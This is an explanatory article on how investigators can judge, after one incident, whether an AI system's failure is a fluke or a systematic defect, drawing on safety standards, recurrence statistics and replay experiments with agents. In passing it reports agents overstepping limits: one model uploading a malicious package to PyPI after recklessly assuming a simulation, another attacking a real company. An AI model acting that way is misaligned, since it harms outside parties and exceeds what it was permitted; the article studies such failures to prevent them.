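# Telling a one-off AI failure from a systematic defect after a single incident

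## What makes a failure one-off or systematic

During a cybersecurity test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its language model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. After a failure like this, someone has to decide whether it happened by chance or came from a flaw that will cause more failures.

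A carmaker faces the same decision after one crash of a driverless car, and so does a hospital after one wrong reading of a scan. The *incident* is the one observed failure from which the investigation starts. A *one-off failure* has a low chance of recurring even when the same circumstances return. A *systematic defect* is a property of the system that makes it fail repeatedly under some identifiable set of circumstances, and it is latent for as long as nobody has recognised it. (Product-liability law has its own meanings for "defect".)

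### One failure rate, several kinds of system

Most real failures sit somewhere between the two. Their place on the scale depends on the chance that the system fails again when the same circumstances return, and their practical importance depends also on how often those circumstances arise. The *operating distribution* describes how often each kind of situation comes up in real use. With it, the overall failure rate is a simple sum over situations:

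overall rate = Σ (share of use in situation *s*) × (chance of failure in *s*)

Very different systems can have the same total. Take three assistants that each fail once per million requests.

| Where the assistant fails | Share of all requests | Chance of failure there | Failures expected in 1,000 reruns of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with equal chance | All of them | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
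| In one family of requests | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| On one rare request | 1 in 1,000,000 | Certain | 1,000 |

At ten million requests a day, each assistant produces about ten failures a day, so a chart of daily failures looks the same for all three. But the assistant that always fails on one rare request has a bug that an engineer could find and remove. It is also the riskiest one to give a new customer, because it will fail every time if that customer's work consists of the rare request. The assistant with the evenly spread risk would still fail once in a million requests for any customer.

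A system's *failure region* is the set of inputs or situations in which it fails with substantial probability. The assistant with the rare fatal request has a tiny, sharply bounded failure region, while the assistant with the evenly spread risk has none. Whether a 1-in-1,000 chance is "substantial" depends on how serious a failure would be. A single incident proves that the overall failure rate is above zero, but the investigator can't tell from the incident alone which row of the table applies.

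Whether a failure counts as systematic also depends heavily on how finely one describes "the same circumstances". Most software either always fails or never fails in circumstances specified down to the last pixel and bit of memory, but the same software fails at some rate when the circumstances are described only as "driving at night". Calling a defect systematic is useful when the description is broad enough for the circumstances to recur and narrow enough for failure to be common within them.

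### Random and systematic failure in engineering

Engineers drew a similar distinction long before machine learning, in functional safety, the discipline that deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quoted the definitions from the field's general standard, IEC 61508, on a mailing list for safety engineers. A random hardware failure occurs "at a random time" and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Morgan found the definition of random failure incomplete, and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, makes the same distinction.

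IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic because software doesn't wear out. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, also list software faults as systematic, and they say that sorting failures by cause helps engineers prevent the next one and make judgments about repair. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics still applies to software failures, although some have concluded otherwise from this classification. Software that fails on a given input will always fail on it, but the inputs may well arrive at random, and so the failures do too. The assistant with one fatal request fails in this way, from a fixed cause but at unpredictable times.

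Both standards are concerned with things that are broken. In the usual software vocabulary, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts from an international glossary, a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, and a failure can follow when the system encounters the fault. A driver-assistance system can cause harm without any fault of that kind, because its camera or algorithm is not good enough for the scene. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers such cases and explicitly mentions machine learning. It calls the weakness a "functional insufficiency" and the specific conditions of a scenario that turn it into a hazard "triggering conditions". The draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a system that cannot handle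 uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. ISO concedes that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they need different countermeasures.

The ISO 21448 vocabulary fits AI incidents better than the older pair of terms because it divides every failure into two parts. In the PyPI incident, the open internet connection was a triggering condition. The other part was what the model did once it had the connection, and repairing the network does not change that behavior.

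Programmers also distinguish bugs by whether they recur on a retry, which matters for anyone who plans to rerun an incident. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, separated "Bohrbugs", which fail again on every retry, from "Heisenbugs", which vanish when someone restarts the program and tries again. Gray worked at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, and tested the idea on error logs from several dozen systems. The logs came from a spooler, a program that queues print jobs. It ran as pairs of processes, and when one process detected a fault and stopped, its partner retried the operation. The partner failed too in only one of 132 cases.

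Many Heisenbugs are systematic defects whose failure regions are hard to reproduce, so it would be a mistake to count all 131 as one-off failures. Gray attributes typical Heisenbugs to rare hardware conditions, full storage or overflowing counters, and race conditions, where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. The faulty code remains after a successful retry, and it will fail again when the same timing or load recurs. A retry was enough for Gray, who wanted to keep machines running, but an investigator needs to know whether the failure will happen again.

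Gray's ratio also comes from a favourable sample. The hypothesis concerned software that had gone through design reviews, testing and months or years of production. By then, most of the bugs that cause a failure on every retry are gone. Of the 166 system failures that Tandem's customers reported over seven months, about a third were "infant mortality", meaning recurring problems in new products. A newly released AI system probably resembles those new products more than the old spooler.

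### Why learned systems blur the line

An image-recognition network gives the same answer whenever it is given the same picture. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes such a network, part of an emergency braking system, as deterministic and systematic, with no memory of earlier images. The paper nonetheless treats the network's failures as random, with a failure probability equal to the long-run share of wrong answers on images drawn at random.

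The reason is the same as for ordinary software, but it matters more here because a camera on a moving car will almost never record the same pixels twice. Knowing that the system always fails on one exact input is therefore of little use, and the investigator needs to know how far the failure extends to similar images. With a conventional program, an engineer can often read the faulty line and work out every case it affects. A network has no faulty line to read because its behaviour is spread over millions or billions of numerical weights.

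Treating the failures as random can also hide a defect. The braking analysis combines the detector's results on several images with a binomial model, which assumes that each miss is independent of the others. If a detector missed one image in a hundred and the misses were independent, it would miss three in a row once in a million times. But three consecutive frames of the same pedestrian in the same bad light are nearly identical, and a deterministic network that misses one will probably miss the others, so the true rate of three misses in a row could be close to one in a hundred.

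Language models add randomness of their own. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore fail in, say, 3% of runs. Chance determines which runs fail, but the weights, prompt and settings determine the failure rate, so it stays at 3% as long as they don't change. At a million similar prompts a month, that makes 30,000 failures, each of which looks like bad luck to the user who sees it.

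The effect compounds in a *language-model agent*, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, because each step is another chance to fail. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a ruinous choice, a 500-step task would fail about 39% of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token, does not remove all the variation. A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digits is enough to swap the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores, and the rest of the text can then differ too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits Thinking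 Machines Lab with the diagnosis that the computation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request lands in.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B. The change reduced throughput by roughly 61.5%, a loss another team later cut to about 34%. In a service without such routines, other customers' requests at that moment are part of the circumstances of an incident, but a log of the failed conversation won't contain them.

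### Where the cause can lie

Saying "the model did it once" assumes that the model was the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an agent's visible mistake, such as misreading a request, as the final result of earlier causes in the system and its surroundings.

Some of those causes lie in training. Methods that adjust a model's weights can unintentionally affect other abilities, and training data can be false, unrepresentative or deliberately poisoned. User feedback can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. Other causes lie in the software around the model, including the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

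An AI system's environment can cause systematic failures that look random. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that normally consults a customer's order history but falls back on generic advice whenever a limit on the number of lookups blocks it. The customer sees no reason for the unhelpful answers, although they recur whenever the agent hits the limit. Failures can also come from the people who configure, maintain and operate the system. In a study of 1980s mainframe-class machines, Gray set aside new-product problems and some disc failures, then attributed 42% of the remaining failures to system administration, 25% to software, 18% to hardware and 14% to the environment. The percentages shouldn't be carried over to AI, but system administration is still a place to look for the cause.

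A case from spring 2026 shows how a persistent configuration fault can look like random variation in a model's performance. Users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of them to the model's weights. One change was meant to save computation by clearing the model's old reasoning, once, from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its course. The bug affected only sessions that had crossed the idle threshold, so a user who retried the same request in a fresh session would have escaped it and might reasonably have put the trouble down to chance. Anthropic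 found the early reports hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

The first diagnosis of the PyPI incident erred in the other direction. In July 2026, Anthropic described it and two other incidents as closer to an operational failure. By September, the company had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that the model was reckless in pursuing its task. There was also a real misconfiguration, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incident.

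### Deciding what would count as a recurrence

If a failure has several causes, it is unclear what counts as a repeat of it. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeat occurrences should count as one incident or many. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a workable test, which assigns two incidents to the same failure mode if the same concrete mitigation would detect or prevent both.

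Whether two incidents count as the same failure can depend on the mitigation being considered. In another incident that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, which it recognised as real but assumed was a permitted target. Cutting the internet connection would have stopped both that attack and the PyPI upload, so they count as one failure if that is the mitigation. They count as separate failures if the mitigation is training a model not to mistake the internet for a simulation, because that would not have prevented Opus 4.7's attack. An investigator should therefore name the suspected cause before counting recurrences.

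Four methods can then supply evidence. Investigators can rerun the incident unchanged to see how often the failure returns, then rerun it with one thing changed to see what the failure depends on. They can test many variations of the incident to see how wide a range of them causes the failure. Tools that read a model's internal activations can sometimes reveal what information the model was using when it failed. Investigators can also search past records and monitor new ones to see whether the failure has already happened to someone else and how often it happens in real use.

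## What one failure implies before any test is run

Even before an investigator reruns anything, a single failure is some evidence that the system fails often in that situation, because situations with high failure rates produce more than their share of incidents. How strong that evidence is depends on how unevenly failures are spread across situations, which is usually unknown after one incident.

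### The two-level model

Suppose that situation *x* arises with probability *p(x)*, and that the system then fails with probability *q(x)*. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use the same two steps for language-model agents, but with success in place of failure. They draw a task from a population, then draw the outcome from that task's success probability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five identical runs and denies it in the other two. If the airline's policy forbids the refund, a reasonable guess at *q* for that request is 0.6.

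The overall failure rate is the average of *q* over all situations, written E[*q*]:

E[*q*] = Σ *p(x)* *q(x)*

Once a failure has happened, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from situation *x*:

P(*x* | failure) = *p(x)* *q(x)* / E[*q*]

An *exact rerun* means running the system again from the recorded state with nothing deliberately changed. If the incident came from *x*, an exact rerun fails with probability *q(x)*. Averaging over every situation the incident could have come from gives the expected *recurrence rate* on exact reruns, the share of them in which the same failure happens again:

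Σ P(*x* | failure) × *q(x)* = E[*q*²] / E[*q*]

The expected recurrence rate when the incident is rerun is E[*q*] + Var(*q*)/E[*q*], where *q* is the failure probability in a given situation and the mean and variance are taken across situations. If every situation is equally risky, the variance is zero and a rerun is no more likely to fail than any other case. Any variation in risk raises the expected recurrence rate above the average failure probability.

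Suppose a system fails with probability 0.0001 in 99.9% of situations and with probability 0.5 in the other 0.1%. The ordinary situations add 0.0000999 to the overall failure rate and the failure-prone ones add 0.0005, for a total of about 0.06%. The failure-prone situations account for 83% of that total, so there is about an 83% chance that the observed failure came from one of them. An exact rerun therefore has about a 42% chance of failing (0.83 × 0.5), roughly 700 times the overall rate.

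In this example, the true failure rate for the incident is either 50% or 0.01%. The 42% expresses uncertainty about which rate applies, and no situation in the example fails 42% of the time.

### The assumed spread decides the answer

The worked example assumes that the investigator knows how *q* varies, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. All four systems below fail in about 0.06% of cases overall. The last three fail with probability 0.0001 in situations outside the bad cluster.

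| Assumed spread of failures | Chance that the incident came from the bad cluster | Expected recurrence rate on exact reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Every situation fails 0.06% of the time | No cluster | 0.06% |
| 1% of situations fail 5% of the time | 83% | 4% |
| 0.1% of situations fail half the time | 83% | 42% |
| 0.05% of situations always fail | 83% | 83% |

One failure isn't enough to distinguish between these systems. The best source of information about the spread is repeated runs of similar systems on many different tasks.

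Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in results that lies between queries rather than between repeats of the same query. In the two-level model, when each run either passes or fails, the expected recurrence rate equals E[*q*] plus the intraclass correlation times (1 − E[*q*]). For a rare failure, E[*q*] is close to zero, so the recurrence rate is roughly the intraclass correlation.

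*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.78 between repeats of the same task for Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks, with a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. The instability was concentrated in about a quarter of the tasks, and results on the rest hardly varied between repeats. Other agents keep failing on whole classes of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task of one type right in all three attempts.

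These figures suggest that an agent's failure is quite likely to recur on a rerun, but I would not apply the 0.78 figure to a one-in-a-million incident. Benchmark designers choose tasks that agents often fail, and rare failures may be distributed differently. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied rarer failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the chance that individual queries would produce an undesired behaviour, and found that many queries had a small but non-zero chance, often below 1%. Much of the risk came from the few queries with the highest chances, broadly as in the worked example. However, many of the queries were written to provoke the behaviour, so they don't represent ordinary use.

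The recurrence rate also depends on how finely a "situation" is defined. A software failure can depend on hidden conditions, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the activity of other programs on the same computer as an example. If *x* includes that activity, *q* may be close to 1, but if *x* leaves it out, *q* is an average over busy and quiet moments and may be small. Splitting situations more finely never lowers E[*q*²]/E[*q*]. For deterministic software described down to the last bit, *q* is always 0 or 1, so *q*² equals *q* and the formula gives a recurrence rate of 100%. That figure isn't useful if those exact circumstances never return, so a sensible *x* for predicting a rerun includes exactly the conditions the rerun can restore.

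The model also assumes that *q* has not changed since the incident, which fails if the developer has since updated the system. It also treats the incident as a random draw from all the system's failures, which is often untrue.

### What counting can establish

Estimating a failure rate requires knowing the *exposure*, the number of comparable situations in which the failure could have happened. If a system has failed once in a million such situations, the natural estimate is one failure per million. But under a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 per million, a factor of about 220. If the true rate were at the lower limit, the probability of seeing at least one failure would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper limit, the probability of seeing at most one would also be 2.5%.

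A defect is also possible when the failure does not recur. By the "rule of three", a failure that has not appeared in *n* independent trials has a rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A hundred clean reruns therefore can't rule out a recurrence rate of up to about 3%.

The same arithmetic tells an investigator how many reruns to plan. If the true recurrence rate on reruns is *r*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* reruns is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the investigator wants this to be at most 5%:

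- A failure that returns half the time needs 5 reruns.
- A failure that returns 5% of the time needs 59.
- A failure that returns 1% of the time needs 299.

Five successful retries of a failed prompt rule out very little. A failure that recurs in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of not appearing in five retries.

Rerunning one incident more times does not show how the system behaves in other situations. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate, instead of the correct 0.073. A single incident provides only one task, so a thousand reruns would measure that task's *q* very precisely, but no other task's.

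### The likelihood ratio

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a result is if the defect is systematic than if the failure was a one-off. Multiplying the prior odds of a systematic defect by this ratio gives the odds after the result.

In the worked example, the odds that any given case belongs to the bad cluster are 1 to 999. A failure is 5,000 times more probable inside the cluster than outside it (0.5 against 0.0001), so the incident raises the odds to about 5 to 1, or the 83% given earlier. If the first rerun also fails, the odds rise by another factor of 5,000, and the case almost certainly belongs to the cluster. A clean first rerun only about halves the odds, to 2.5 to 1 in favour of the cluster. Five clean reruns bring the probability down to about 14%.

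The likelihood ratio depends on how often the suspected defect would cause a failure, so an investigator can't calculate it just by calling the defect "systematic". Suppose the bad cluster covers 1% of situations and fails 5% of the time, as in the second row of the table. Five reruns without a failure then have a ratio of 0.77, and the probability of a systematic defect falls only from 83% to 80%. Multiplying the ratios from several different tests raises further problems, which are better addressed in the final weighing of the evidence.

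### Why a noticed incident is not a random failure

A braking error that injures a pedestrian starts an investigation, but the same error on an empty road may go unreported. If the system fails in situation *x* with probability *q(x)*, and those failures are noticed with probability *n(x)*, the expected recurrence rate for a noticed incident becomes E[*nq*²]/E[*nq*].

Differences in which failures get noticed can move the estimate in either direction. Suppose that, in the worked example, failures in ordinary situations are ten times as likely to attract attention as failures in the bad cluster. The chance that a noticed incident came from the cluster drops from 83% to 33%, and the expected recurrence rate on exact reruns drops from 42% to 17%. If cluster failures are instead ten times as likely to attract attention, the two figures rise to 98% and 49%. An incident that people noticed because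 it was dramatic may also share its cause with many harmless failures, so the failure may recur without ever being dramatic again.

Examining a system because it failed also inflates the estimate of its failure rate. Suppose 100 products each have a true failure rate of one in 100 million and have each handled a million cases. On average, one failure will occur among them. The company whose product failed will estimate a rate of one per million, which is 100 times too high, and the true rate will lie below the 95% interval. The interval assumes that somebody chose the system and the period before knowing that a failure had occurred, but after an incident, people usually choose them because of the failure.

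A failure chosen for investigation looks bad partly because of bad luck. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* repeated 50 tasks for which it already had a recorded run. Recorded failures tended to be worse than the repeats of the same task, and recorded successes tended to be better. This is regression to the mean, and it means that a rerun of a failed task should be expected to show some improvement even if nobody has fixed anything.

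### What one failure does to a reliability claim

For safety-critical software, assessors often start from a claim about the overall failure rate and ask how much a failure weakens it. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem after one of them joined discussions about software for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The target was fewer than one failure per 1,000 demands, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown. They started from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before testing. With that prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the software meets the target.

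Suppose the software fails on the 1,000th demand and engineers repair the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright argue that this can be too lenient because an early failure is evidence of poor software. After one failure, their rule requires a total of 6,635 demands, counting those already run, so the repaired software must handle 5,635 more without failing. That number would be 6,634 if the failure came on the first demand, and 2,033 if it came on the 4,602nd, because the software had worked for so long before. The rule does not treat the repair as an improvement, but it also does not account for the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault.

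A single failure can reduce confidence in a system far more when that confidence rested on something other than testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, set a slightly different target, a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, one failure roughly doubles the total demands required, from 4,602 to 9,229. They then assume that the assessor can only say how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of three ranges, and they use the worst prior that fits those beliefs. After one failure, the requirement becomes 52,320 to 62,567 demands, depending on the ranges. With some choices of range, no number of later successes would be enough.

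For example, an assessor might start out 90% sure that the software has no faults. That belief justifies growing confidence as long as the software keeps working, but a single failure proves it wrong. The assessor must then rely on beliefs about how bad the software might be if it does have faults, which they may have had little reason to consider before.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this conservative approach to driverless cars. They consider a company that attributes a fatal crash to "bad luck" and asks to continue testing without a redesign. Even if the company is right, it may be unable to drive far enough to demonstrate it. To claim fewer than 4.12 fatal events per billion miles with 95% confidence, it needs 1.15 billion miles containing only that one fatality if it starts from a uniform prior. With the conservative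 method it needs 3.88 billion, even if it was 90% confident beforehand that its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers.

All these calculations treat demands or miles as independent and concern only the overall failure rate. The nuclear regulator in Littlewood and Wright's account would not license software with a known fault, however good its test statistics. That seems right to me, because the inputs that trigger the fault may matter much more to the next user than the average failure rate does.

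### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The next failure may be unrelated to the first. While breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases examined. It works because a case taken out of the sample would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind appears once in the full sample.

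*STADS* (2018) introduced the method to software testing by treating program behaviours as species and each automatically generated input as a sample. If testing has not yet exposed an error, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will do so.

One way to estimate the chance that the next case brings a new kind of failure is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. After one incident in a million cases, that estimate is one in a million. The estimated overall failure rate is also one in a million, which leaves no probability for a repeat of the first failure. One observation is far too little for this method, and the result would be badly wrong for an assistant that always fails on one rare request. Still, a bare count doesn't support the common assumption that the next failure will resemble the last.

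When there are more failures, the answer depends on which ones count as the same kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* groups failures that share a mitigation. The instructions for one version of the grouping require a mitigation specific enough that two engineers would build equivalent mechanisms from its description, which rules out mitigations like "be more careful".

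The researchers tried their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model judge found failures in 738 of the test sessions, and a clustering program sorted these into 538 kinds, so most kinds must have appeared only once. In simulations that drew randomly from these sessions, the chance of seeing a new kind of failure in the next session started at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10% over 3,000 sessions. The number of kinds fell to 451 when a language model did the final grouping by mitigation, and rose to 1,473 when the judge could list several failures per session.

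At the extreme, a tester could count every failure as unique. The researchers simulated this with a system that fails in 5% of sessions, and the chance of a new kind of failure stayed at 5% however long they tested. Under that rule no failure ever recurs, while a tester who puts all failures into one category counts every failure after the first as a recurrence. An investigator who chooses the categories only after the second failure can therefore classify that failure as either new or a recurrence.

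## Rerunning the incident, unchanged and then with one change

Rerunning the incident measures how often the failure returns in the same situation, which an investigator could otherwise only guess. The investigator first saves the system's state and logs before anything overwrites them. They then restore the system to a point before the failure, check that the restored run behaves like the original, and run it again unchanged. It is worth changing something only after that, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result came from the change or from the replay software.

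### What to save

Logs may be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The researchers recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation begins. To reconstruct an agent's run, an investigator also needs the exact model version, the temperature and random seeds, and the state of each tool before, during and after its use.

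*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a driving test into six components: the road scenario, the other road users, the sensing, the position estimate, the vehicle's physical response and the computer running the software. A car's record should cover all six. The record for a diagnostic model can be less extensive, but hospitals can easily lose its most important part, the unprocessed image.

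| | Driverless car | Diagnostic model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Raw camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data with exact times; map; position estimates | Original image file and scanner settings | Every prompt, tool result and web page, in order |
| Version and settings | Software, model weights, sensor calibration | Weights, preprocessing code, decision threshold, scanner software | Model version, temperature, surrounding code |
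| Internal state | Objects the software was tracking; timing of messages between components | Usually none, unless the model compares earlier scans | Files, databases, login tokens, clock, position in the random-number sequence |
| Outputs | Planned path, steering, braking, actual motion | Raw score as well as the final label | Reasoning, actions and their results |
| Surroundings | Movements of other road users; weather; road surface | Patient's position; any contrast agent | Rate limits and errors in outside services |

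If the state is gone, the investigator can still build a *re-enactment*, a new scenario that resembles the incident and runs from the start. A failure there shows that the system can fail in this way, but it may fail more or less often than it would in the original circumstances.

Reruns also need to be isolated from the real world. An agent that wrongly refunded a customer may issue the refund again in every rerun, and an agent with an open internet connection could publish a second malicious package.

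### Checking that the restored run matches the original

*Replay fidelity* is how closely a restored run matches what the original system would have done. Agreement among several runs restored from the same saved state doesn't prove high fidelity, because they can all be wrong in the same way.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) demonstrated this with 24 saved states from a test environment for agents. Tools failed at random, in 5% of calls in one condition and 20% in the other. A fixed script made all the decisions, so no language model added variation. The researchers restored five copies of each state, confirmed that they were identical to the original, and started each with the same random seed as the live run. The five restored runs matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states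 at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but it does not record how much of the sequence a program has already used. The live run was partway through its sequence when the researchers took the snapshot, while the copies started at the beginning. Once they also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

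The final grades never differed, because the script retried each failed tool call until it worked. Someone who compared only the grades would have found the reruns perfectly faithful. A real agent might try something else after a failed call, though the experiment did not test that.

The restored run therefore has to match the record of the original run step by step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) checks for this match in a simulated back office for an online shop. Before changing anything, the software repeats every recorded action and confirms that the environment's responses match the recorded ones byte for byte.

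How strict the comparison should be depends on the investigator's next step. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the original's printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised that to 68. Most of the extra mismatches under the declared settings, such as a different expiry time in a login token, did not affect the result. When Liu and Lu compared only the database and the test results, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to 4. Ignoring differences in the printed text is safe only when the recorded actions stay fixed, because a live agent could react to them.

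Two runs can match on every check and still differ in ways that appear later. In one AppWorld case, two restored runs had matching outputs, databases and test results, but one had accumulated 20 different login tokens while the other had received the same token every time. Liu and Lu then had both runs log out with their current token and try to use their first one. The run with 20 tokens could still add a playlist, but the other could not, because it had just cancelled its only token. The list of cancelled tokens was in memory, outside the database that the checks compared.

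Exact replay may be impossible for a model on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests again with the same seed to one such service, and none of the four comparable responses matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. Four responses is a small sample, but other customers' requests can affect the output, as explained earlier. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) recommends measuring the share of replayed decisions that match the recorded ones and reporting it with the results.

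### Running the incident again unchanged

A perfect replay can't measure how often a failure recurs. If the investigator restores every random number, the failure will return every time, even if it was a one-in-a-million accident. The investigator should restore the random numbers to check that the setup reproduces the original run, then let them vary, with everything else unchanged, to measure the recurrence rate.

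The failure rate also depends on where the rerun starts. Rerunning the task from the beginning measures how often the whole system fails in this way, while rerunning it from just before the failure measures how often the system fails once it has got that far. If an agent rarely reaches that point but almost always fails from there, the first rate will be low and the second high.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares full reruns with replays from the point of failure, using 536 failures by teams of language-model agents doing web tasks. Its system, SymTrace, records every model response and tool result. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded responses as long as their requests match the record. It then lets the agents continue live from the step that human annotators had marked as the failure. With the temperature at zero throughout,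 the same failure returned in 67.97% of full reruns and 80.78% of replays from the marked step.

SymTrace's gain over a full rerun was larger when it could hold more of the run fixed. Most replays reused only two or three recorded steps, and for those the gain was 9.8 percentage points. For replays that reused nine or more, it was 25.7 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents' runs repeatable. In one case, three replays with identical histories produced three different unsupported answers. In another, the original request to Wikipedia succeeded, but the replayed request failed because Wikipedia had received too many requests.

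A language model labeled each rerun by whether it contained "the same failure". Luan and colleagues audited 72 of these labels; they agreed with 64, found 5 wrong and could not settle 3. All five errors were missed recurrences, so the true recurrence rates may be slightly higher.

The results also show that one clean rerun establishes little. The same failure appeared in all three full reruns for only 41.42% of the cases. But full reruns reproduced the failure 67.97% of the time on average, so at least 81% of the failures must have returned at least once in three attempts. For replays from the marked step, the same calculation gives at least 95%.

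These agents failed so often that a failed rerun is weak evidence unless it repeats the original failure. The study included 536 of the 600 original runs as failures. The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. At least one rerun failed for 39 of the 54 runs.

Canale and Soulis call a failure systematic if the agent fails at least two of three attempts. Of 124 clean failures, which exclude technical errors and runs that hit the step limit, 78 qualified. They retried each failed task twice, so the original run appears to count as one of the three attempts. If so, one more failure was enough, and a task that the agent fails only 30% of the time would be labeled systematic about half the time after one failure (1 − 0.7² = 51%).

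They therefore added a stricter check, replaying each run five times from its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. Each replay repeated the agent's original action and then let the agent continue. They kept the failures that became successes in at most one of the five replays, which left 62 of the 78. When they tried the procedure on a stronger agent, three failures passed the two-of-three rule, but the agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the replays. Three cases are few, but two failures in three attempts can easily be bad luck for an agent that usually succeeds.

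### Changing one thing

If a failure recurs often enough, investigators can test for its cause. A *counterfactual replay* runs the system from the recorded state with one thing changed. A *placebo rerun* uses the same replay process but keeps the original action or input. The placebo is needed because restarting by itself gives the system another chance to succeed.

Canale and Soulis use this comparison to score how well a language model diagnoses another agent's failure. The diagnosing model reads the whole failed run, then names one step and one replacement action. The original agent continues from there five times, and five placebo reruns start from the same step. The score is a subtraction:

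repair score = (share of changed reruns that succeed) − (share of placebo reruns that succeed)

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 percentage points on the 62 calibrated failures, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63.

When the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action as a placebo, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without subtracting this placebo rate, a randomly chosen diagnosis would have looked moderately useful. When the same failures were restarted from their first irreversible action, only 3.5% of continuations succeeded. The chance of recovery evidently depends on where the replay starts, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the change.

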